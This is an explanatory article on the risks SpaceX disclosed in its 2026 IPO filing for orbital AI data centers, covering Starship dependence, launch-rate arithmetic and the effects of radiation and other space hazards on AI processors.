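# What SpaceX's IPO Filing Says Could Go Wrong With AI Data Centers in Orbit

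## The filing and the plan it describes

An orbital data center is a solar-powered satellite, or a group of them working together, that carries processors for running artificial intelligence (AI) models. SpaceX, the American rocket and satellite company that Elon Musk founded in 2002 and still leads, plans to build very large numbers of these satellites and calls the product "orbital AI compute". It described the plan, and why it might fail, in the documents for its June 2026 initial public offering (IPO).

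Some of those reasons became public on April 21, 2026, when the news agency Reuters quoted from the still-unpublished filing in *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026). SpaceX described its projects for orbital computing, and for industry in orbit, on the Moon and beyond, as early and technically complex, and warned that they "may not achieve commercial viability". It also warned that the computers could malfunction or fail in "the harsh and unpredictable environment of space", and that failure or delay in developing Starship, its large rocket, would slow or limit the company's growth. Reuters contrasted these warnings with Musk's remark at Davos in January that AI data centers in space were "a no-brainer". Victor Tangermann's *SpaceX Admits AI Data Centers in Space May Be a Really Terrible Idea* (2026), on the technology site Futurism, repeated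 the same three excerpts and drew the contrast more sharply.

The excerpts come to about 90 words. SpaceX published the document a month later as its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with a 38-page section on risks. All three excerpts match headings in that section, with some rewording. Each heading states a danger and the paragraphs under it give the reasons, so readers in April had the conclusions without the reasoning, which left room for guesswork. Tangermann, for example, wrote that SpaceX had acknowledged that AI chips may wear out much faster in space, although the words Reuters quoted refer only to malfunction and failure. The full text is closer to Tangermann's reading, since SpaceX lists vibration, temperature swings, radiation and debris among the things that can shorten a satellite's useful life.

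### From private draft to share sale

An initial public offering, or IPO, is a company's first sale of shares to the general public. Founders, employees and private investors hold the company's shares until the IPO, after which anyone can trade them on an exchange. SpaceX sold newly issued shares, so the money went to the company rather than to its existing shareholders.

A company holding an IPO in the United States files a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of share markets. The form includes the company's accounts, describes its business and lists its risks. SEC staff check whether the disclosure is complete and ask for changes, but they do not judge whether the shares are a good buy. The cover of SpaceX's S-1 has the standard notice that the SEC has neither approved the shares nor confirmed that the text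 is accurate.

A company may first send the SEC a confidential draft, so that the staff can comment and the company can make corrections out of public view. But the SEC asks the company to publish the S-1 at least 15 days before it starts its roadshow, the round of presentations to investors. SpaceX published its S-1 exactly 15 days before its roadshow began.

The prospectus is the part of the S-1 that the company gives to investors. It stays "preliminary" until the company sets the price. The most relevant parts here are the Business section, where SpaceX explains what it intends to do, and the Risk Factors, which are headed passages about things that could make the investment lose value. As Reuters noted, US law requires these passages, and they also protect the company against later lawsuits, which makes it harder to tell from them what its managers believe.

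| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Musk makes the "no-brainer" remark at Davos |
| February 2 | SpaceX's merger with xAI, Musk's AI company, takes effect |
| March 30 | Date on the confidential draft of the S-1 |
| April 1 | News outlets report that SpaceX has submitted a draft |
| April 21 | Reuters quotes from the unpublished filing |
| May 20 | SpaceX files the S-1 publicly, with price and number of shares still blank |
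| June 1 | SpaceX files Amendment No. 1 |
| June 3 | SpaceX files Amendment No. 2, with the price and number of shares filled in |
| June 4 | The roadshow begins |
| June 11 | The SEC declares the S-1 effective and SpaceX confirms the price |
| June 12 | Trading starts on the Nasdaq exchange under the symbol SPCX |
| June 15 | The sale closes |

The merger came eight weeks before the date on the draft. Until then, SpaceX's business had been rockets and Starlink, its satellite internet service. With xAI it acquired the Grok family of AI models, the social network X, and Colossus and Colossus II, two large data center complexes in and around Memphis, Tennessee. Orbital computing joins these businesses, and the prospectus is the first document in which SpaceX had to describe the combination to investors at length.

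The fullest text from before the sale is SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed the day before the roadshow. SpaceX offered 555,555,555 shares at $135 each, or $75 billion in all. The final price was also $135, which valued the whole company at $1.77 trillion, according to the Daily Record's *Musk's SpaceX prices record $75B IPO at $135 a share* (2026). The previous record for an IPO was the $25.6 billion that the oil company Saudi Aramco raised in 2019, according to GovConWire's *SpaceX Raises $75B in Record Initial Public Offering* (2026).

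The banks that handled the sale then used their option to buy another 83,333,333 shares, which brought the total to 638,888,888. At $135 each, those shares cost investors $86.25 billion. *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) lists SpaceX's "gross proceeds" as about $85.7 billion, but Amendment No. 2 had listed the same figure as the net amount, after the banks' fees and other expenses. The figure is more likely to be the net amount, because it is less than investors paid. SpaceX intends to spend the money on AI computing infrastructure, rockets and launch sites, and larger satellite fleets. Musk kept about 82 percent of the votes.

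### Why SpaceX wants to compute in orbit

SpaceX begins its case in the Business section by arguing that demand for AI computing is growing faster than the power supply on Earth. US generation rose by 0.1 percent a year between 2008 and 2023, and by less than 3 percent a year from 2023 to 2025. The company also cites industry estimates that US computing demand reached 62 gigawatts in 2025 against "power generation" of 49 gigawatts. (A gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor.) The 49 gigawatts make sense only as the power available to data centers, because elsewhere in the prospectus SpaceX equates 100 gigawatts with roughly a fifth of US power production, which would put the total near 500.

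SpaceX says solar panels in space generate more than five times as much energy per unit of area as panels on the ground, because they face the Sun continuously with no air in between. A rough check supports this. Sunlight above the atmosphere delivers about 1,360 watts per square meter. A panel in a sunny desert receives about 1,000 at noon but averages perhaps 250 after accounting for night, low sun and cloud, so the ratio is a little over five. SpaceX also says the Sun contains about 99.8 percent of the solar system's energy. That figure matches the Sun's share of the solar system's mass, and it has no bearing on the cost of a kilowatt-hour in orbit.

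Speed is the other attraction. A new data center on the ground needs land, permits and a grid connection, and SpaceX cites an industry norm of about two years for a new 100-megawatt site. A satellite generates its own power. Yet the company's record on the ground weakens this argument, at least at today's sizes. SpaceX says it brought the first part of Colossus into service in 122 days, inside an existing factory building, and the first part of Colossus II in 91 days. It relies heavily on gas turbines to power its data centers. The argument gets stronger at the much larger sizes SpaceX projects, where turbines, gas supplies and suitable sites could all run short.

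The company has chosen a dawn-dusk Sun-synchronous orbit. A satellite in a Sun-synchronous orbit passes near the poles, and its orbital plane turns slowly through the year so that it keeps the same angle to the Sun. In the dawn-dusk version, the satellite follows the line between day and night, so it is in sunlight nearly all the time. Satellites in most low orbits pass through the Earth's shadow on every circuit and need batteries to get through it.

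The solar array powers the processors, which turn almost all of that power into heat. There is no air to carry the heat away, so it can leave only as infrared radiation from large panels called radiators, which SpaceX plans to keep facing deep space. Lasers link the satellites to one another and to the Starlink network, which sends the results to the ground. SpaceX singles out inference as suitable work, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests rather than training a new one. Inference splits easily into separate jobs, so a fleet of modest computers can share it.

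Much of this builds on the V3, the next Starlink internet satellite. SpaceX calls the V3's core design complete, but the satellite had not yet flown as of June 2026. The AI version drops much of the radio equipment and adds AI processors, bigger radiators and solar arrays with about five times the output. SpaceX expects to fold each satellite up for launch and do no significant assembly in orbit. It claims that its work on Starlink means it has "already solved the hardest part" of developing the new satellites, and says the main remaining problem is scale.

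### Timetable, targets and customers

SpaceX expects to begin deploying the satellites "as early as 2028". By the end of the decade, it intends to have the first "shells" (layers of satellites that share an altitude) in place and to begin earning money from them. Before either can happen, Starship has to start carrying payloads to orbit, which SpaceX expected in the second half of 2026. SpaceX concedes in the prospectus summary that the timeline for the plan's largest goal "may be difficult or impossible to determine".

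That goal is to launch 100 gigawatts of new computing capacity every year. In its market estimate, SpaceX cites a forecast by the research organization RAND that the world's data centers will need 235 gigawatts in 2030, of which 70 percent, or about 165 gigawatts, will serve AI. One year of launches at the target rate would add capacity equal to about 60 percent of that AI demand. SpaceX argues that such forecasts run low because they are based on the limits of power supply on Earth. That may be so, but it means the target depends on demand that nobody has yet measured.

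SpaceX believes a smaller version of the plan, at about 10 gigawatts a year, would still be a "commercially attractive" business with strong returns, although the passage includes no figures for cost or price. The prospectus also describes ambitions far beyond the main target of 100 gigawatts a year. SpaceX writes of factories on the Moon that would build millions of AI satellites and send them into space with an electromagnetic launcher. One of Musk's share awards depends partly on data centers away from Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of compute a year, a thousand times the main target.

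SpaceX plans to sell AI software, which runs on its own Grok models, and computing capacity, which it would offer to "a limited number" of outside customers. It already has one such customer for its computing capacity on the ground. In May 2026 the AI company Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 to use about 325,000 Nvidia processors in the two Colossus complexes. Either side can end the contract on 90 days' notice after the first three months. The contract is good evidence that AI companies will rent computing in bulk from SpaceX. But it covers no satellites, and a customer who can leave at such short notice gives little security for hardware that has to earn back its cost over years in orbit.

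### The scale of the plan

In June 2026, the month of the share sale, SpaceX showed a design for its first AI satellite, the AI1. It would supply about 150 kilowatts, compared with the 100 kilowatts given in the prospectus for early satellites. It would measure about 70 meters across, roughly the wingspan of a large airliner. That size is plausible. If the solar cells convert a quarter of the sunlight that reaches them, generating 150 kilowatts takes about 440 square meters of cells, roughly the area of a basketball court.

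If each satellite's full 150 kilowatts went to computing, one gigawatt would require about 6,700 satellites (1,000,000 ÷ 150). Colossus and Colossus II together provide one gigawatt. To match in orbit the capacity it already has in and around Memphis, SpaceX would therefore need a fleet about 70 percent as large as Starlink, which had some 9,600 satellites in March 2026 after seven years of launches. SpaceX deployed just over 3,000 satellites in 2025, and at that pace launching 6,700 would take more than two years.

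SpaceX supplies two planning figures for calculating the weight of the satellites and the number of flights: 100 kilowatts of computing power per metric ton of satellite, and 100 metric tons per Starship flight. Combined with the AI1's power, these figures give the following.

| New capacity per year | AI1 satellites | Mass to orbit (metric tons) | Starship flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigawatt | 6,700 | 10,000 | 100, or two a week |
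| 10 gigawatts | 67,000 | 100,000 | 1,000, or about three a day |
| 100 gigawatts | 667,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000, or 27 a day |

Even the top row is a large undertaking. By March 2026, SpaceX had put about 7,400 metric tons into orbit in total, less than a single gigawatt would require. In 2025, a record year, it launched about 2,200 metric tons, more than 80 percent of the world total. The smaller version of the plan would require launching 45 times SpaceX's 2025 mass every year, and the full version 450 times. SpaceX hopes that later Starships will carry 200 metric tons, which would halve the number of flights but not reduce the total mass.

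The last two columns depend on SpaceX achieving 100 kilowatts per ton. To meet that figure, an AI1 could weigh no more than 1.5 metric tons, including its solar array, radiators, processors, lasers and thrusters. SpaceX says the total mass per satellite and the exact area of the arrays "continue to be refined". If the finished satellite weighs three tons, both the tonnage and the number of flights double.

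SpaceX has applied to operate up to one million satellites. A million AI1s would supply 150 gigawatts, so the company would reach that limit in 15 years if it added 10 gigawatts a year, or in 18 months at 100 gigawatts a year, not counting replacements for worn-out satellites. The full target thus implies either much more powerful satellites than the AI1 or a fleet of several million. SpaceX leaves both possibilities open, since it expects the power of each satellite to grow and mentions "potentially millions of satellites" in the prospectus summary.

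### What the plan needs

Orbital computing will pay only if launch is cheap, the hardware lasts, SpaceX can get enough chips and money, computing in orbit costs less than on the ground, and the company gets permission. Each condition is necessary, so confidence in the whole plan must be lower than confidence in any one of them. As an illustration, if each had an 80% chance of being met and the chances were independent, all five would be met about a third of the time. In reality, the conditions are linked. Cheap Starship flights would also make failed satellites cheaper to replace and the final product easier to sell, while expensive flights would hurt the plan at every stage.

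Launch comes first for that reason. SpaceX aims to cut the cost of reaching orbit by at least 99 percent from its historical average, and it counts on recovering and reflying both stages of Starship to do so. The hardware must then work for years without a technician, because SpaceX does not expect to repair processors in space. It plans to weed out weak ones by testing them on Earth. The chips must come from outside suppliers, with whom SpaceX has no long-term contracts, or from Terafab, a chip factory project with Tesla and Intel. The Terafab partners have yet to agree on specific projects, schedules or spending. The money from the IPO must cover rockets, satellites and ground data centers at the same time.

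The business ultimately depends on data centers in orbit becoming cheaper than those on the ground, and SpaceX is careful to say it believes this can happen "eventually." Sunlight is free, but SpaceX must still pay for the satellites that collect it and the rockets that launch them, and ground data centers will keep improving in the meantime.

The plan depends on government approvals that are largely outside SpaceX's control. The Federal Aviation Administration must license the launches and the returns to Earth, and it must grant a waiver before a Starship can come back to its launch site. Regulators in the United States and abroad must also approve the radio frequencies, the measures against space debris and the number of satellites. SpaceX tells investors that it cannot promise these approvals will arrive in time, on acceptable terms, or at all.

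## Dependence on Starship

SpaceX opens the Risk Factors by warning that any failure or delay in developing Starship "at scale", launching it often enough or reusing it would delay or limit the company's growth. It lists orbital AI compute among the businesses that would suffer. SpaceX's other rockets, Falcon 9 and Falcon Heavy, cannot take over the job because they cannot deploy the V3 Starlink satellite, on which SpaceX is basing the AI satellite.

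Starship has two stages. The lower stage, a booster called Super Heavy, has 33 engines that fire for a little over two minutes before it drops away. The upper stage, usually called the ship, has six engines and carries the payload to orbit. SpaceX designed both to fly back to the launch tower, where two mechanical arms catch them as they descend. Ground crews could then refuel and relaunch them.

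### What SpaceX must achieve

Some of the conditions in the risk factor concern the rocket itself. SpaceX needs heat shields that survive repeated re-entries, engines that crews can refurbish quickly, and frequent, reliable returns of both stages to the launch site. Its experience with Falcon 9 helps most with the booster. Falcon boosters have landed more than 680 times, but they never reach orbital speed. Starship's upper stage re-enters at nearly 8 kilometers a second. If a booster separates at a fifth of that speed, it carries one twenty-fifth as much kinetic energy per kilogram, because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed.

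On the ground, SpaceX must also find land for launch sites in several places, expand its rocket and engine factories, secure enough electricity, and build plants beside the pads to make liquid oxygen and liquid methane. A fully fueled Starship holds roughly 5,000 metric tons of propellant. A thousand flights a year would use about 14,000 metric tons a day, or some 700 truckloads at 20 tons each, so it makes sense to produce the propellant on site.

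The number of launch pads also limits how often Starship can fly. SpaceX has two Starship pads in Texas and three under construction in Florida, according to Spaceflight Now's *Starship returns to Earth* (2026). With five pads, 1,000 flights a year would mean a launch from each pad every 44 hours, and 10,000 would mean one every 4.4 hours. The towers would also have to catch two returning vehicles for every launch. SpaceX warns that a mishap could put pads out of action, and using the same towers for launches and catches increases that risk. In November 2024, a launch damaged the tower that was supposed to catch the booster minutes later, so SpaceX had to bring the booster down in the sea.

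The company also needs approvals from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and its prospectus mentions "public and regulatory tolerance for anomalies" during the move from test flights to frequent service. The AI satellites will stay in low orbit, so the plan does not require refueling Starships in orbit. SpaceX needs orbital refueling for the Moon and Mars but had not attempted it when it wrote the prospectus. Orbital computing could therefore go ahead even if the lunar program stalled.

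### Full reuse and partial reuse

Near the end of the risk factor, SpaceX writes that "AI compute satellites at scale need full Starship reusability to be economically compelling." It does not define "at scale" there. Without full reusability and rapid turnaround, it says, Starship could still launch early AI satellites, but more slowly and at higher cost. SpaceX could therefore put a small fleet in orbit without full reusability, but the business case for a large one depends on it.

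SpaceX recovers Falcon 9's booster and nose cone but throws away the upper stage, which limits how cheap each launch can get, according to Scientific American's *SpaceX’s targeted $1.75-trillion valuation rests on engineering that hasn’t happened yet*. One Falcon 9 booster had flown 35 missions by June 2026. Building the booster accounts for about 60 percent of the price of a Falcon 9 that flies only once, so recovering the booster alone could save no more than that, even if reuse cost nothing. SpaceX is counting on a cut of at least 99 percent from the historical average.

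Manufacturing would also limit SpaceX if it recovered every Super Heavy but lost every ship. By its planning figures, ten flights would launch 100 megawatts of computing, the size of one new ground data center. That would use up ten ships and 60 engines, which seems manageable for a first fleet. Adding 10 gigawatts in a year would use up 1,000 ships and 6,000 engines. At 100 gigawatts a year, SpaceX would have to build 27 ships a day, but it would need only 100 new ships a year if each could fly 100 times.

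Even the smaller version of the plan, at 10 gigawatts a year, therefore almost certainly needs full reuse. A successful first deployment in 2028 would not show that SpaceX can achieve this, because the company could manage that deployment with ships that fly only once.

SpaceX also has to refly recovered boosters quickly. The number of boosters it needs is roughly the number of flights per day multiplied by the days between one booster's flights. SpaceX has reflown two Super Heavy boosters, after 131 and 221 days. At 1,000 flights a year and 131 days between flights, it would need about 360 boosters. It would need 19 if each booster flew once a week and three if each flew once a day.

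### How many flights the plan needs

SpaceX made 170 launches in 2025, almost all with Falcon rockets. These launches carried an average of 13 metric tons each. Reaching 10 gigawatts would require 1,000 Starship flights a year, nearly six times the number of launches in 2025, and reaching 100 gigawatts would require 10,000 a year, or 59 times the 2025 number.

Starship's first two flights to orbit each carried 26 Starlink V3 satellites with a total mass of about 44 metric tons, or about 1.7 metric tons per satellite. At the planned ratio, an AI1 could weigh only 1.5 metric tons. SpaceX would have to make its first AI satellite lighter than the V3 it is based on, despite adding processors and enlarging the radiators and solar array. Removing radio equipment will save some mass, but 1.5 metric tons looks optimistic.

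The table gives the number of flights, rounded to two significant figures, under four sets of assumptions. It counts only new capacity, not replacements for satellites that fail or wear out.

| Mass of one 150-kilowatt satellite | Payload per flight | Flights per gigawatt | Flights a year for 10 gigawatts | Flights a year for 100 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 metric tons (SpaceX's ratio) | 100 metric tons | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
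| 1.7 metric tons (same as a V3) | 100 metric tons | 110 | 1,100 | 11,000 |
| 3 metric tons | 100 metric tons | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| 1.7 metric tons (same as a V3) | 44 metric tons (flown so far) | 260 | 2,600 | 26,000 |

The bottom row probably understates the payload, since SpaceX may have flown its first orbital missions with less than a full load. But a Starship that can lift 100 metric tons to an eastward orbit would lift less to the AI satellites' orbit, which passes near the poles, because the rocket would get no help from the Earth's rotation. Large folded satellites could also fill the payload bay before they reach the weight limit.

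Scientific American reported an outside figure of one Starship flight every four and a half hours by 2028. That is about 1,950 flights a year, enough for 19 gigawatts at SpaceX's planning figures. The article links this rate to a leaked schedule for a crewed Moon landing in September 2028 and does not derive it from a number of satellites. It also quotes George Sowers, a former rocket engineer now at the Colorado School of Mines, who put the number of refueling operations for a lunar mission at 14. Nearly 2,000 flights would cover more than 100 such missions, so the rate probably reflects SpaceX's wider ambitions for Starship.

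In August 2026, Musk was aiming for a lower target of at least one Starship flight a day within about a year, according to Vested Finance's *SpaceX’s First Earnings Report Was Strong*. Daily flights would add about 3.7 gigawatts a year at the planning figures, a little over a third of the amount in the smaller version of the plan.

Past growth was much slower than that. SpaceX's launches rose from 98 in 2023 to 138 in 2024 and 170 in 2025, or about 32 percent a year. At that pace, the company would pass 1,000 launches a year in 2032 and 10,000 in 2040. Starship launches could increase faster, because each flight should need less new hardware, but they start from only a handful. Starship's schedule has also slipped. In November 2024, Kathy Lueders, then the general manager of the Texas launch site, talked about up to 25 Starship launches in 2025 and a first catch of the ship within six months.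 SpaceX launched five that year, and the catch took two years.

In a separate risk factor, SpaceX warns that the timeline for its most ambitious projects, and the launch rate they require, may be impossible to determine.

### Starship's record to December 2026

SpaceX had launched Starship 15 times by early December 2026: twice in 2023, four times in 2024, five times in 2025 and four times in 2026. By the usual count, ten launches succeeded and five failed. A launch can count as a success even if SpaceX loses the booster on its way back, because the count is based on the ascent and the flight's main goals.

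SpaceX caught its first Starship booster in October 2024 and two more in early 2025. It launched the second and third again. One broke up before splashdown in May 2025, and the other made a controlled splashdown that October. SpaceX then moved to version 3 of the rocket, with new engines and many other changes.

Version 3 of Starship first flew on flight 12, on May 22, 2026, two days after SpaceX published its S-1. One booster engine shut down on the way up, and more failed as the booster tried to fly back, according to Spaceflight Now's *Musk praises “epic” Super Heavy-Starship launch* (2026). SpaceX had planned a gentle splashdown, but only one engine restarted for the landing and the booster hit the water at high speed. The ship also lost an engine, but it released 20 dummy satellites and two modified Starlinks, then came down under control in the Indian Ocean.

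The FAA treated the loss of the booster as a mishap and required a SpaceX-led investigation before Starship could fly again, according to Spaceflight Now's *FAA requires SpaceX-led mishap investigation before resumption of Starship launches* (2026). The agency closed its review on July 13, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. agency closes Starship review ahead of SpaceX’s next test flight* (2026), 52 days after the flight. That was a modest delay for a test program. A 52-day halt would hold up about 140 flights and 1.4 gigawatts of computing at 1,000 flights a year, or about 1,400 flights and 14 gigawatts at 10,000 a year.

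Flight 13, on July 24, again ended with a booster splashdown that Spaceflight Now's *Super Heavy-Starship rocket chalks up mostly successful test flight* (2026) called "hard." The ship released 20 real V3 satellites below orbital speed, so they burned up, as planned.

Starship reached orbit on September 28 on flight 14. One of the ship's engines shut down early, so controllers checked its condition before firing a single engine to reach orbit. The ship then released 26 Starlink V3 satellites for regular service. SpaceX had told investors to expect the first payload delivery in the second half of 2026, and it met that schedule. Controllers brought the ship down in the Pacific after three hours, earlier than planned, and the booster made a controlled splashdown off Texas.

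On flight 15, which began on November 13, SpaceX tried to catch both stages. The booster's engines stopped too soon on the way back, and its guidance system diverted it to the Gulf of Mexico, according to Greenwood's *What Elon Musk’s SpaceX Starship Catch Means for Moon Missions* (2026). The ship released another 26 satellites in orbit and returned to Texas after about 22 and a half hours. The tower caught it there, the first time SpaceX had recovered a ship, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test* (2026).

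Together, the two orbital flights delivered about 88 metric tons, less than 1 percent of the mass needed for one gigawatt of AI satellites. Launches are getting closer together, though. The gaps between the four flights of 2026 were 63, 66 and 46 days, and SpaceX has scheduled the next launch for December 16 at the earliest, 33 days after flight 15.

### Conditions met so far

| Condition | Position in early December 2026 |
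|---|---|
| Payloads in orbit | Met: SpaceX has deployed 52 working satellites on two flights |
| Booster recovery | Met three times with older versions, the last in March 2025; not yet with version 3 |
| Ship recovery | Met once |
| Recovery of both stages on one flight | Not met; SpaceX tried on flight 15 |
| Reflight | Two older boosters have flown twice; no ship has flown again |
| Durable heat shield | Unproven, because no ship has re-entered twice |
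| High launch cadence | Not met: SpaceX has made four flights this year |

The condition of the recovered ship is the biggest open question. *Elon Musk is already planning a bigger Starship* (Gene, 2026) reports that it could fly again within weeks. A second flight that soon would be the best evidence yet for rapid reuse, but SpaceX plans to use a new ship and a new booster for the December launch. Greenwood notes that the company must first assess the heat shield and engines, and that the catch alone does not prove that a ship can return to service quickly.

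Dan Rasky, who studied heat shield materials at NASA for nearly four decades, in July called the present heat shield design "a dead-end for all missions that require full and rapid reusability" (Lapointe, 2026, *Starship's Heat Shield Looked Great After Flight 13*). He had examined images of the ship with a former astronaut and a former NASA transition official. SpaceX has since brought a ship back to its tower, which shows that the shield can protect a ship through one return from orbit. Rasky's objection is about how soon and how often the same shield can do so again, which only repeated flights can show.

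Engines are a second weak point. Sowers told Scientific American in June that the recurring engine trouble was "not good", and engines shut down early on the next two flights. Starship can lose a few engines and still reach orbit, but a booster that returns with too few working engines may miss its tower or damage it. Having to replace engines after each flight would also slow the turnaround.

Design changes could also delay reuse. Musk is planning a version 4 that would be 40 percent longer, with nine engines on the ship, according to Gene. The larger ship could carry more satellites per flight, but SpaceX would have to show that the new version can be recovered and reflown. Earlier version changes brought new failures. SpaceX lost the ship on each of version 2's first three flights and the booster on each of version 3's first two.

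Jonathan McDowell, who keeps a widely used public catalog of objects in orbit, told Scientific American that he expects SpaceX to make Starship work, but more slowly than some of its fans think. The flights since then fit that view. SpaceX has met two major conditions in two months, but it has not yet flown the same ship twice, and the plan requires each ship to fly many times.

### SpaceX's own payloads first

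Until Starship flies often, SpaceX will have to choose which payloads to launch. In a risk factor about government work, it warns that it may put its own payloads ahead of outside customers and of "additional" contracts with the US government, because of the cost of complying with government contracting rules and its orbital compute goals. The word "additional" suggests that SpaceX would turn down new business before it broke existing agreements.

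The company says that revenue in its Space segment could grow more slowly, its relations with regulators could become strained, and customers or competitors could sue. US federal agencies provided about a fifth of SpaceX's revenue in 2025. Only part of that comes from launches, and Falcon rockets can still serve many of those customers, so most of the revenue is not immediately at risk. But the damage could spread because the government also licenses SpaceX's launches and satellites, and the company needs many more approvals for orbital computing.

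Competition law adds to the risk. SpaceX already launches most of the world's payload mass, and it tells investors that its lead in launch could bring closer scrutiny. Some of its customers are also rivals, including AST SpaceMobile, which, like Starlink, is building a satellite service for ordinary mobile phones. SpaceX launched three satellites for AST SpaceMobile in June 2026. If SpaceX delayed such a customer's launches to make room for its own satellites, the customer could argue that SpaceX was using its dominance in launch to win in another market.

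NASA's lunar program will likely be the first to make SpaceX choose between AI satellites and other Starship flights. The agency plans to land astronauts on the Moon with a version of Starship in 2028, the earliest year SpaceX expects to deploy AI satellites. Sowers's figure of 14 refuelings for one landing is close to the total number of Starship flights since 2023. NASA already has a contract, so the warning about additional government work does not directly cover the lunar program, but the tanker flights would need the same pads and vehicles as the AI satellites.

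Starlink's V3 satellites and its next satellites for mobile phones also depend on Starship. SpaceX's Connectivity segment, which consists mainly of Starlink, is the company's most profitable business and earned $4.4 billion from operations in 2025. While Starship flights remain scarce, each one that carries AI satellites delays that business's expansion.

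## Computers that cannot be repaired in orbit

Even if Starship flies often enough, the satellites it carries must survive launch vibration, temperature swings, radiation and debris without repair. SpaceX warns in its risk factor on the space environment that ground tests cannot fully reproduce any of these hazards. It does not usually insure its satellites, so it would pay for any losses itself.

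### Vibration, temperature swings and impacts

A rocket takes about ten minutes to reach low orbit. During that time, it shakes its payload hard and subjects it to up to 10 times the force of gravity, according to *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite* (Rojas, 2026). This can crack solder joints and loosen connectors. Engineers can test for this hazard better than for the others, by bolting the hardware to a vibrating table. They can also reduce the risk through design. *Nvidia and SpaceX Will Put Vera Rubin AI Supercomputers in Orbit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kyber Galaxy, the computer that the chipmaker Nvidia and SpaceX have designed for the AI satellites, has no internal cables.

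Temperature swings do slower damage. Silicon, copper and circuit board expand by different amounts when they warm, which strains the joints between them. A satellite 650 kilometers up circles the Earth about 15 times a day, so one that crosses the Earth's shadow on every orbit heats and cools about 27,000 times in five years. A satellite in the dawn-dusk orbit avoids most of these swings because it crosses the shadow during only one season each year. But in any orbit, processors also heat up when they work and cool when they are idle. SpaceX can limit that strain by keeping them busy, which requires steady demand.

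Micrometeoroids and small debris strike at around 10 kilometers a second. At that speed, a one-gram fragment carries 50 kilojoules, as much energy as a one-ton car moving at 36 kilometers an hour. SpaceX's AI1 satellite will have a liquid-filled radiator, according to The News International's *SpaceX launches AI1 orbital satellite to power space data centers* (2026). (Despite the headline, SpaceX had only shown the design.) A puncture could drain the coolant and shut down the processors even if the fragment missed every chip. Designers can shield the pipes or split them into separate loops with valves, though either adds mass. Larger debris can destroy a whole satellite.

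SpaceX lists solar storms as a separate risk and says they have already disrupted satellites' propulsion, power and communications. The storms also heat and expand the upper atmosphere, which slows satellites down. SpaceX lost about 40 newly launched Starlinks that way in February 2022. The AI satellites will fly much higher than those Starlinks did, so radiation from the storms is a greater danger to them than drag.

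### What radiation does to a processor

The atmosphere and the Earth's magnetic field block most radiation from space before it reaches the ground. Satellites in low orbit lose the atmosphere's protection but keep some of the magnetic field's. They are still exposed to protons trapped in the field and to cosmic rays from outside the solar system. The AI satellites' orbit passes near the poles, where the field gives the least protection from solar storms.

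A single particle can flip a bit in a chip's memory or logic from 0 to 1 or back. The chip may catch the error, freeze until it restarts, or carry on and produce a wrong result without warning, which engineers call silent data corruption. A particle can also trigger latch-up, a short circuit inside the chip that lasts until the power goes off and can burn the chip out. Radiation also does gradual damage by leaving electric charge in the chip's insulating layers, which makes its transistors leak current and eventually stop switching properly. Engineers measure this cumulative exposure in rads, where one rad is a hundredth of a joule of energy absorbed per kilogram.

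*Safe-NEureka* (2026), a paper on a fault-tolerant AI chip for satellites, estimates that memory circuits in low orbit suffer about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ bit flips per bit per day, or about four a day in each gigabyte (8 billion bits). In geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometers up, extreme solar events can push the rate to 10⁻² per bit per day, or 80 million flips a day per gigabyte. Low orbit is better protected, but an average rate can still greatly understate the number of flips on the worst day.

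Spacecraft builders traditionally use radiation-hardened chips. According to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026), Starlink satellites carry some, but hardened chips cost more, run slower and are several manufacturing generations behind, which rules them out for affordable AI computing in orbit. Another traditional method is to run three copies of a computation and take the majority result, but The Next Web notes that this triples the hardware.

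The AI satellites will therefore need ordinary commercial processors with cheaper protection. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends reserving hardened parts for the functions that most need to be reliable and adding checks around the commercial processors. Memory can store extra bits for detecting and correcting errors. Software can save its progress regularly, repeat critical calculations and reject implausible outputs. SpaceX tells investors that it uses some hardened components, shielding and redundancy, but that these may not be enough.

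### Radiation tests of AI chips

The most detailed public radiation test of a data center AI chip comes from Google's Project Suncatcher, a research program on computing in orbit. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) describes the test. The team exposed Google's Trillium processor and its host server to a proton beam at the University of California, Davis, while the chips ran memory tests, calculations and a complete AI model. The team estimated that a chip behind shielding equivalent to 10 millimeters of aluminum would absorb about 150 rads a year in a dawn-dusk orbit, or 750 over a five-year mission.

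Cumulative damage was the smaller problem. The attached high-bandwidth memory first showed irregularities after 2,000 rads, almost three times the five-year dose. All other tests ran correctly at 15,000 rads, the highest dose the team tried, although only one chip received that much.

Momentary faults were more common. Dividing the dose per fault by 150 rads a year gives the expected time between faults in orbit.

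| Fault | Average dose per fault | Expected interval in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong result without warning, per AI chip | 17 rads | 6 weeks |
| Memory error that the chip detects but cannot correct | 44 rads | 3.5 months |
| Crash of the host server, from its memory | 400 rads | 2.7 years |
| Crash of the host server, from its main processor | 450 rads | 3 years |
| Crash of the AI chip itself | 5,000 rads | 33 years |

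A chip that answers one request a second would make a silent error in about one in 3 million answers. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues consider that rate probably acceptable for inference but want more study of training. A bad answer affects one user, while an error during training can carry over into every later step. With 10,000 chips training one model, a silent error would occur about every six minutes. SpaceX's preference for inference therefore makes technical sense, and Nvidia also presents Kyber Galaxy as a machine for inference.

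The result depends on the shielding. *Google Launches AI Data Center Prototype Into Orbit on SpaceX Rocket* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Google repeated some of its tests after finding that the original setup had shielded the chips more than its satellites would. Ten millimeters of aluminum weighs 27 kilograms per square meter, a noticeable burden if the satellite can weigh only 1.5 metric tons. A proton beam also cannot reproduce the heavy nuclei in cosmic rays, which deposit far more charge per strike and are a well-known cause of latch-up. SpaceX will fly Nvidia's Rubin processors, whose circuits and memory may respond to radiation differently than Google's chips.

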